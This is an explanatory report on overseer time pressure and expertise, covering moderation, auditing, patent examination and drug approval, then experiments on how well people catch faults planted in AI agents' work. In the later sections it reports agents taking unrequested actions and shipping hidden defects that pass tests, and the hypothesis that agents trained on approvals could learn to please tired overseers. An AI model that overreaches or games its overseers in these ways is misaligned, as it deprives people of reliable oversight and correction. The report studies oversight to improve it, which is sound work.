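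Either way, the flaggers did much better than other users, although some of the gap may come from the cases they chose to report. Nearly two-thirds of their notices were about fraud. Their notices had priority, but the median wait for action was only slightly shorter, at 8.4 hours against 9.2 for other notices. They submitted fewer than one in 800 notices, so they could not have reduced the moderators' workload much.

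### An expert review without enough experts

Meta built a second, more expert review, called cross-check, to prevent mistakes it especially wanted to avoid. The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to rule on disputed decisions, published its findings on the program in 2022. Meta had told the Board that it tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day. Even at 99% accuracy, that would mean a million mistakes a day.

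Under cross-check, posts by people and organizations on Meta's lists, such as politicians, news media and business partners, always got another review before Meta took them down. Software also picked out posts by any user if removing them looked like a serious mistake, but staff reviewed these only after the posts from listed accounts.

Posts by listed accounts stayed up while they waited for review, which was when most people would see them. According to the Oversight Board's full opinion, decisions took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. A soccer star posted intimate images of another person without consent, and users viewed them 56 million times before Meta removed them, a delay the company blamed on a backlog.

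If nobody reviewed a post on the other route within two to four days, it "timed out" and Meta applied its original decision. When staff did review posts, they reversed that decision about 80% of the time in early 2022 and about 70% that spring, so many of the posts that timed out were probably harmless too. The share of mistakes may have been lower among them than among reviewed posts, though, because the software ranked the queue partly by how likely a mistake was. A reversal also shows only that two reviewers disagreed. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

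More staff would have allowed more second reviews but would not have fixed how Meta divided expertise between teams. Regional teams knew the language and the country but generally could not apply exceptions, such as the one for newsworthy posts. The Early Response Team above them could, but it lacked that knowledge and depended on them for translations and context. The Oversight Board saw a similar shortage in a case where Meta had wrongly removed an Urdu-language Indian newspaper's report of a Taliban announcement on education for women and girls. The Board asked for more capacity, in all languages, in a separate queue for correcting such errors.

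In its reply on cross-check, Meta committed to eliminating the backlog for listed accounts and to using reviewers who speak the post's language wherever possible, though it warned that waiting for one could sometimes delay a decision. It also said it would explore letting listed accounts' posts time out of the review queue during surges. That would shorten the queue without anyone reading more posts, so a shrinking backlog is poor evidence that reviewers are keeping up.

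### Billions of records without the posts

Users of the EU's database of moderation decisions aren't short of time, as cross-check staff were, but unlike those staff they can't see the posts. Since September 2023, online platforms have had to file a "statement of reasons" in this public database whenever they restrict content or an account. The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in 180 days, or about 245 a second. Software alone made 43% of the decisions. Much of the volume has nothing to do with speech. An independent site, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, attributes hundreds of millions of statements a month to products that Google Shopping delisted.

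Each statement is a form with 35 fields. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) explains that the platform must choose one of 17 broad categories, three of which are catch-alls. Most statements cite a breach of the platform's terms and give little other information.

Academic researchers have made the most thorough published use of the data. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analyzed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the first 100 days. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, later analyzed 1.58 billion statements from the months around the June 2024 European Parliament elections. Platforms had claimed in their risk assessments to take special measures for the elections. Tessa and colleagues found no meaningful change in the number or speed of decisions, but could not tell whether the platforms had done little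 or had taken measures that the database did not show. For example, a measure that stops a post from appearing may never produce a statement.

One set of moderation decisions was clearly linked to the elections. On September 11, 2024, LinkedIn acted against an unusual number of comments that had been up since mid-July, and it gave them the rarely used label of harm to civic discourse or elections. On average, platforms put 41% of their statements into one vague category about the scope of their service, barely less than the 43% in the first 100 days. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields that might have explained more.

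Some of the data can't be right. TikTok filed more than 12,000 statements in which it reported acting on content before anyone published it. X reported that people rather than software made nearly all its decisions, and made them on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own reports for late 2025. YouTube had reported taking 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative, but the database contained only 170,000.

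Better data entry would fix those errors, but it would not let anyone check whether a decision was correct. To check that, a reader needs the post, or at least an account of how it broke the rule. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined one statement from each of 25 platforms, using a language model for the first grading. In 18 of the statements, no free text gave such an account. The sample is tiny, but the larger studies also found that explanations were usually generic.

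The database also omits every post that a platform wrongly left up, because platforms owe a statement only when they restrict something. Its billions of records therefore can't be used to calculate a detection rate. The statements don't record how long a moderator spent on a decision or whether the moderator could read the language. The Oversight Board learned about cross-check's delays, reversal rates and missing language skills by questioning Meta.

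## What do audits, patent examination and drug approval show about deadlines?

Auditors, patent examiners and drug regulators have hours or months for each case rather than seconds. Someone else sets their time limits, such as a filing date or a fixed number of hours per case. Researchers have used those limits to study what happens when trained people get less time. Studies of code review and moderation have left that question largely open.

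### Auditors in the busy season

A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its business. The audit team samples transactions, asks the company for supporting documents, and records each check in a file, signed by whoever did it. Managers budget hours for each part of the work. Most American public companies end their financial year on December 31 and must publish audited accounts soon afterwards, so much of the year's auditing falls in a few months known as the busy season.

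Auditors who are running out of time may ask for more or work late. Some instead record a check as done when they haven't done it, which the profession calls *premature sign-off*. This is worse than ordinary rubber-stamping because it leaves a false record for more senior reviewers to rely on.

Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*, surveyed 776 current and former auditors, mostly from the four largest firms. Some respondents volunteered accounts of something close to premature sign-off, though the researchers did not ask how common it is. A senior manager recalled that staff had "basically not done" one of the most critical sections of an audit when the firm issued its report. Another respondent remembered managers and partners who "would sign off on just about anything" towards the end of the season.

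On average, respondents had worked 65 hours a week in their last busy season, with a peak of 80. They thought that audit quality starts to fall at about 60. However, 29% thought that hours made no difference to quality, and nobody measured the quality of their audits. The survey went to accounting graduates of three universities, of whom 22% completed it, and more than half of the 776 had already left auditing. (Those who had left gave much the same answers as those who had stayed.)

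The respondents' accounts of what suffers are more useful than the 60-hour figure. Health and personal relationships came first, but 49% listed documentation among the three things that suffer most, and 34% listed professional skepticism, the habit of doubting what a client says. One team had trouble getting documents for the transactions in its sample, so it drew a new random sample, hoping those documents would come faster. The finished file could look complete, but redrawing the sample defeats the purpose of sampling, because transactions with missing paperwork may be the ones with something wrong.

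López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, looked for signs of the same problem in published accounts. *Workload compression* is the extent to which an auditor's clients close their books at the same time. In 8,384 annual company accounts from 2006 to 2009, they found that companies with a December year-end had larger "abnormal accruals", the part of profit that comes from accounting adjustments and that a statistical model can't explain. These companies were also more likely to narrowly reach certain profit targets. Both patterns can be signs that managers have manipulated the figures and auditors have let them.

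Companies that close their books in December may differ from others in ways unrelated to auditors. But the patterns were stronger where the auditor's workload was more compressed, which is harder to explain by differences between companies alone. Later research by Joshua Khavis of the University at Buffalo also linked overwork at accounting firms to poorer audits, even when employees were satisfied with their careers (described in Manne, 2021).

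A 1990 experiment by Linda McDaniel gives better evidence of cause. She had staff auditors work on the valuation of a company's inventory under different amounts of time pressure. With less time, they got more done per hour but did a worse job of the audit. However, Persellin and colleagues cite a study by Agoglia and others in which reviewers with heavy workloads still tended to choose a face-to-face review, the more thorough kind, when the risk of a misstatement was high.

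The evidence on expertise in auditing resembles that from code review. In a 2002 experiment, Owhoso, Messier and Lynch planted errors in audit files from two industries, and auditors caught more of them in the industry they specialized in. Studies of whole firms are less clear. Clients of firms that specialize in an industry often seem to get better audits, but Miguel Minutti-Meza found in 2013 that the difference disappeared when he matched these clients with similar clients of other firms. The two results are compatible, because a firm's share of an industry is a crude measure of what the people on a particular audit know.

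Auditors rate expertise highly but rarely see a lack of it as the problem. In the survey by Persellin and colleagues, 53% named either the right staff or enough staff as the biggest contributor to a good audit. Lack of technical expertise ranked well below understaffing, deadlines and fatigue as an obstacle.

### Patent examiners who lose time when promoted

Each time the US Patent and Trademark Office promotes an examiner, it cuts the time allowed per application by 10 to 15%, presumably because it expects senior examiners to be faster. A patent examiner reads an application, searches for *prior art* (earlier patents and publications on similar inventions), and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. On average this takes only 19 hours of work, spread over a process that can last years.

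Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications that the US patent office decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners could not explain the results. Because supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, promoted examiners should not receive better inventions than before.

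The table shows the hours for one of the most complex fields and one of the simplest, and the change in the share of applications that examiners granted. The last column adjusts for examiners' years at the Office.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Grant rate compared with GS-7 | Same, allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
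| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +3.8 points | +2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

With about half the time, then, the same examiners granted 10 to 19 percentage points more applications. The overall grant rate was 68%.

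The mistakes lean towards approval because the law requires an examiner to grant an application unless they can state a reason to refuse it. Obviousness is the most laborious reason to give, since the examiner has to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. It made up about 45% of the grounds for rejection overall, and its share was 5 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. Examiners at the higher grade also seem to have searched less. On average, examiners found 55% of the prior art cited in a patent, with the applicant supplying the rest, and the examiners' share was also 5 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. This evidence is weaker, because it covers only successful applications and the gap shrinks to 2 points after allowing for experience.

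To check whether the extra patents were good ones, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. When examiners had granted the US patent at GS-14, the foreign applications were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed in both places than when they had granted it at GS-7. On average, 44% succeeded in both.

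Promotion also brings less supervision, but any resulting carelessness doesn't seem to explain the rise in grant rates. Examiners gain the authority to sign off their own decisions only at the last two steps in the table, and the grant rate rose at the earlier steps too. Supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks earlier, but then we would expect examiners to stay lenient. Instead, grant rates jumped on promotion and then drifted down the longer examiners stayed in a grade. After nine years at GS-14, the rate was more than 5 points below its level just after promotion.

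Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to prepare rejections in the time they have, until another promotion reduces that time. If so, experience partly compensates for having less time, but slowly. The decline was observed among examiners who stayed in one grade for years, so it may not apply to those who rose quickly.

The study estimates from these results that the grant rate would fall by about 14 points if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7. The Office would then refuse roughly 46% of applications rather than 32%. If all the extra refusals were correct, examiners with their actual hours were missing about three in ten of the applications they should have refused. This figure is a rough substitute for a detection rate, and it relies on the generous assumption that a GS-7's hours are enough to judge applications correctly.

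*Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019), in the trade publication IPWatchdog, attacked a later paper by the same two professors for assuming that the Office grants many bad patents. It called their conclusions about giving examiners more time "seemingly innocuous". Examiners with more time might also refuse some good inventions, and a count of grants doesn't show whether the refused inventions were good or bad. The results from Europe and Japan partly answer this concern. The finding that examiners decide differently when they have less time doesn't depend on whether the Office grants many bad patents.

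### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for deciding on a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications within a set time. The limit is six months for priority drugs and 10 months, originally 12, for others. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing the fees, which paid for many of its staff.

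Approvals soon clustered at the deadline. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, calculated that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals did not peak this way before the deadlines existed.

It is less clear whether the hurry made drugs less safe. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved near the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US label. The FDA objected that it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA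 official, also said that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline.

Carpenter corrected the figures that summer to 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He admitted omitting "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too.

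The revised percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With so few drugs, a few forgotten warnings were enough to bring the ratio from nearly 5 down to 3. The new figures also don't fit Throckmorton's remark, since only 28% of the drugs count as near the deadline. The two sides evidently disagreed about when the drugs were approved as well as about the safety problems.

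The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covered 337 drugs and controlled for each drug's target disease, priority status and novelty, as well as the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts. The study found no statistically significant difference in how often companies discontinued particular forms of a drug, such as one strength of tablet.

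This check was not independent, because it had the same lead author and covered many of the same drugs. Drugs also don't reach the deadline at random. If reviewers argue for longer about a drug with worrying data, it may end up near the deadline and turn out to be dangerous even if they didn't rush. However, the comparison group included drugs that took even longer, which counts against this explanation. Two later papers, by Nardinelli and others and by Schick and others, questioned whether the original result was robust. A link between deadlines and safety problems is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that patent examiners grant more patents when they have less time.

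Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied deadline pressure that doesn't come from law. Across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, nearly 19% of drug approvals came in December, compared with the 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries. Official review periods don't explain this pattern, because they run from the date of each application. It probably arises because people like to finish pending work before a break.

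Drugs approved in these surges later had more reported side effects, including more deaths. December's drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not appear to time their applications for a December decision. But doctors and patients report side effects unevenly, and a popular drug attracts more reports because more people take it. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed review causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. They could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they leave open whether rushing does more harm than good.

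Regulators can hurry without noticing because delay is much more visible than the mistakes that haste causes. Everyone can see that an agency has missed a deadline or approved few drugs this year, but a bad approval may take years to come to light, and even then nobody can be sure that an extra month would have prevented it.

### An inspector's last visit of the day

Food-safety inspectors show a smaller effect over a much shorter time. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analyzed thousands of inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, the earlier working paper found that inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further visit in a day. If that decline compounds, they cite about 12% fewer on the fifth visit than on the first. Inspectors also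 cited 5.1% fewer violations when an inspection could run past the end of their shift.

Inspectors also cited more violations after visiting somewhere with poor hygiene, so two equally dirty kitchens can get different reports. An overseer working through a queue of AI agent logs may be subject to both effects, and anyone who records the order of the logs could test for them.

### The rule on disclosing auditors' workloads

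If time and experience affect the quality of an audit, investors might want to know how much of each the auditors had. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors, adopted a rule in November 2024 that would have told them. It applied to firms that audit at least one of the larger listed companies. As CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Pulls Rules on Audit Firm Metrics* explains, these firms would have had to publish figures in eight areas, both for the firm as a whole and for individual audits. The accounting firm Pease Bell lists them:

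- involvement of partners and managers
- workload
- training hours
- experience of audit staff
- experience in the client's industry
- staff retention
- allocation of audit hours
- restatements, meaning corrections to accounts that the firm had already approved

Retention and restatements were for the firm as a whole only.

Thomson Reuters' *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* reports that investor advocates had long asked for such data because shareholders vote on whether to keep a company's auditor and have little information to guide them. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, warned that the requirements could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing public companies, according to WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025). That concern is reasonable because collecting the figures costs a small firm more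 per client, but the AICPA also represents the people whose workloads the rules would have revealed.

The rule needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but never received it. The SEC's chair and another Democratic commissioner resigned in January 2025 as the administration changed, and on February 11 the PCAOB withdrew the rule, along with a related one on firm reporting. Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reported that both rules stayed on the board's agenda. The securities lawyer Dave Lynn thought mandatory disclosure unlikely in the foreseeable future but pointed out that a company's audit committee, the directors who deal with the auditor, can ask for the figures.

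Workload figures would have been hard to interpret. A team that works long hours may be exhausted, or it may have found something suspicious and stayed to investigate. An average also hides the worst weeks, such as the 80-hour peaks in the survey by Persellin and colleagues. Of the 54 current auditors in that survey who blamed outside pressures for their workload, 35 mentioned the PCAOB itself. A regulator that asks for more records can take up time it wants auditors to spend checking.

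### What applies to overseers of AI

The patent results suggest that when overseers of AI run short of time, their mistakes will tend towards whatever happens if they find no problem. For a user of an AI agent, that usually means clicking "allow", and for an outside evaluator it means the release goes ahead on schedule. Checks that require comparing several documents, as judging obviousness does in patent examination, are likely to suffer most. One example is checking a reassuring sentence in a system card's summary against test results 200 pages later.

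The size of the effect is much less certain. Patent examiners apply legal tests that courts have refined for generations, and they must pass written exams in patent law to reach GS-13. Auditors have accounting standards, and drug reviewers have clinical trials with outcomes fixed in advance. Readers of a system card have no comparable agreement on which results should stop a release, and extra hours may do little for someone who doesn't know what a bad result looks like. In the code review experiments, people who took longer were not reliably better at finding the planted faults.

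Drug regulators can also put far more labor into each decision. Cohen and colleagues note that an application can exceed 100,000 pages. If those pages were as dense as the Fable 5 card, one person reading at average speed would need about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, to read them. The FDA's drug center had about 2,400 employees in 2005 for 100 to 150 new applications a year. That is about 16 to 24 employees per application, though many of them had other duties. By comparison, SecureBio had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra.

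The FDA can also keep a drug off the market until it has finished reviewing the application. OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card on the day it released the model, so the public had no time to examine the card before the release.

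## How well do people catch faults in the work of AI agents?

People who supervise AI agents miss many of the faults that researchers plant in the agents' work. In three experiments from 2026, supervisors stopped 14%, 39% and 60% of the faults. The experiments differed in how often faults occurred, how easy they were to see and who was looking for them.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

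The lowest figure comes from a study of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Claude Code used to leave permission decisions to the user by default. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most subscription plans. In this mode, a program called a classifier makes the decisions by sorting actions into safe and risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment on how well people made these decisions.

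A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.)

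Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout.

Having a person check the commands that the classifier allowed would have added almost nothing. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers refused six of them, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, since testers refused 5% of them, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

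Anthropic ran this study to support a decision about its own product. Its article doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people are less careful when an agent can't damage anything they care about. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software practitioners, 82% said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers protecting their own files would probably catch more than 13.6%, but it seems very unlikely that they would catch 89%.

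The decline over a session is also uncertain, because Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, so some of the drop may reflect differences between testers rather than changes in each tester's performance over the session.

The classifier's score needs to be read alongside the rate at which it blocks harmless commands, because a program that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The experiment includes no count of harmless commands that the classifier or the testers refused. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted.

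In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is sensible only if they review those changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

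Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and some may choose manual approval when the work is risky.

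### Faults that are common and easy to read

People did far better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

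One group of 34 people approved or refused each action separately. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they could clearly tell the two apart. The 59.6% may understate how well they caught faults, because 30 of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

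These participants spent only about eight seconds on each decision. But more than a third of the actions they saw were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session. The prompts also described each action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, and were too few to tire anyone much. Any of these differences could explain the higher score, and Yan did not vary them separately.

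Another group of 35 people first set standing rules for types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They mostly chose "ask me each time". They then approved many of the assistant's requests and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. But they felt no less in control than the people who had blocked 60%.

### Hidden defects in finished code

Overseers can be just as wrong about whether they have checked work properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write six short Python programs. Each program had to pass a set of automatic checks, which the researchers warned covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. For instance, one program for adding up members' charges ignored refunds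 instead of subtracting them.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. These steps would not necessarily reveal that the program ignored refunds. To see that, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund, or read the relevant lines of code. In another five cases, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognize the defect.

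People who missed a defect were usually confident that the program met its requirements, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.1 when people missed the defect and 4.3 when they fixed it, so an overseer's confidence is a very weak sign that the work is sound. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, at 3.5 for misses and 4.1 for successes. However, they gave these ratings after each task, so finding a bug may itself have made them feel more thorough.

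Programmers who rated themselves as more skilled fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages amount to about two defects out of 12 and eight out of 14. If the beginners had fixed three more, they would have done better than the intermediate group. The trend is still plausible because it fits the finding that auditors catch more errors in the industry they specialize in. Programmers' experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

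People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. As in code review, finding a defect itself added time, because people then had to repair and retest the program, while those who noticed nothing had no reason to continue. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped people catch the defects they missed. The researchers could have reduced this problem by measuring time only until a participant first noticed the defect.

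A comparison of individual tasks also suggests that time isn't enough to catch faults. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on a program that was meant to merge overlapping class times but also merged back-to-back classes, and one in 12 fixed the defect. They spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the program that ignored refunds, and nine in 12 fixed it.

Participants fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks. The researchers then showed them how their programs had performed, and in the next three tasks participants fixed 51.4%.

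| What participants did | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 10 | 18 |

After seeing their results, participants checked about as often as before but chose better tests and better understood what the tests showed. Every participant saw their results, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the improvement came from practice alone. Participants could also tell from their results that the study contained traps. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Code reviewers told to look for security flaws improved even more, and they too knew there was something to find.

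This kind of suspicion may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as only suggestive, since just six people had the second sequence.

### Plans and single commands

People may oversee agents better when they judge larger units of work. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

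Neither figure measures how often people catch faults. Most commands are harmless, and if 2% of them deserved refusal, a perfect overseer would approve 98%, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove rubber-stamping. The planted commands are much better evidence of that. Users also often reject plans for reasons other than a fault. They may have described the task badly or thought of a better approach after reading the plan.

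Plans also come before the work starts, when changing course is easy, whereas refusing a command interrupts work in progress. The people who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with. If plans get more attention only because there are fewer of them, developers could get the same benefit by showing fewer prompts.

Approving a good plan doesn't stop an agent from carrying it out badly. A plan to "subtract refunds from each member's charges" would have looked correct to the people who received a program that ignored refunds. Anthropic planted its faults only in single commands. To find out whether plans improve oversight, researchers could plant the same fault in a plan for some people and in a single command for others.

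There is better evidence about which arrangement people like. In an experiment described in *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people from a university community tried both confirming an agent's work at intermediate points and confirming it only at the end. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports that 81% preferred the intermediate points. Shukla and colleagues also surveyed 21 software engineers, 11 of whom wanted the agent to check in at key milestones. But people can like an arrangement that protects them poorly, as Yan's participants did when they set their own rules.

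### How developers supervise agents at work

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the experiments suggest. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default (answers could overlap). Over three-quarters said they take more care with requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. They may well do so on their own machines, but the survey relies on self-reports.

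A third of respondents admitted that they had become less careful over time, and deadlines make this worse. One developer interviewed for the same study said of having three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or haste. An agent that infers its user's preferences from past approvals could therefore get them wrong.

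*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025. Much of their oversight happened before the agent started, when they restricted what it could access, drafted a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because small jobs finished quickly. That may no longer be a good reason, since agents now run for hours.

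One developer still approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Others took shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows the danger of relying on tests, because every hidden defect in the experiment had passed the automatic checks. It is unclear how common these habits are, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

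As people gain experience with AI agents, they seem to approve fewer steps and watch for trouble instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the difference as small. Interruption counts don't measure how many faults users missed.

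### The argument that agents push people out of the loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame these failures on the way companies design agents rather than on careless users. Users have to get their own work done while judging a rapid stream of plans, commands and explanations. Nearly all of these are routine, so approving them becomes automatic.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over time, people who delegate a task lose practice at it and become worse at noticing when it goes wrong. They draw on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may become better at producing whatever tired people will approve.

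The claim about attention has the most support. It fits the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, even if some of it has other causes. The claim about losing skill has less support, since neither Anthropic nor Dissanayake's team followed people over months. In the programming experiment, people who often delegated long tasks to AI were no worse at fixing hidden defects than those who seldom did, but 36 participants are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The feedback loop is so far only a hypothesis.

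Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as it goes along. Participants in the programming experiment improved between rounds, which suggests that people can adapt, but they improved only after someone had shown them what they missed. At work, an overseer who approves a hidden defect may not hear about it for months, if ever.

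Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including breaks, rotating staff, and planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether overseers catch them. Planted errors would give employers a detection rate for their own staff and give overseers feedback they seldom get from ordinary work. They acknowledge that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

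## Can disclosing more make oversight worse?

In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants had evidence of a defect on their screens and did not recognize it. One response is to show people more, such as the AI's reasoning, a model's workings or the complete test results. Critics have warned since the 1970s that extra information may not help, and some think it does harm.

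### Four objections to more disclosure

The oldest objection to disclosing more is that overseers have limited attention. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A regulator who spends an hour on one chapter of a system card has an hour less for the others.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider object to legally required disclosures, such as loan terms. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their view that most people find the flood of information neither understandable nor useful.

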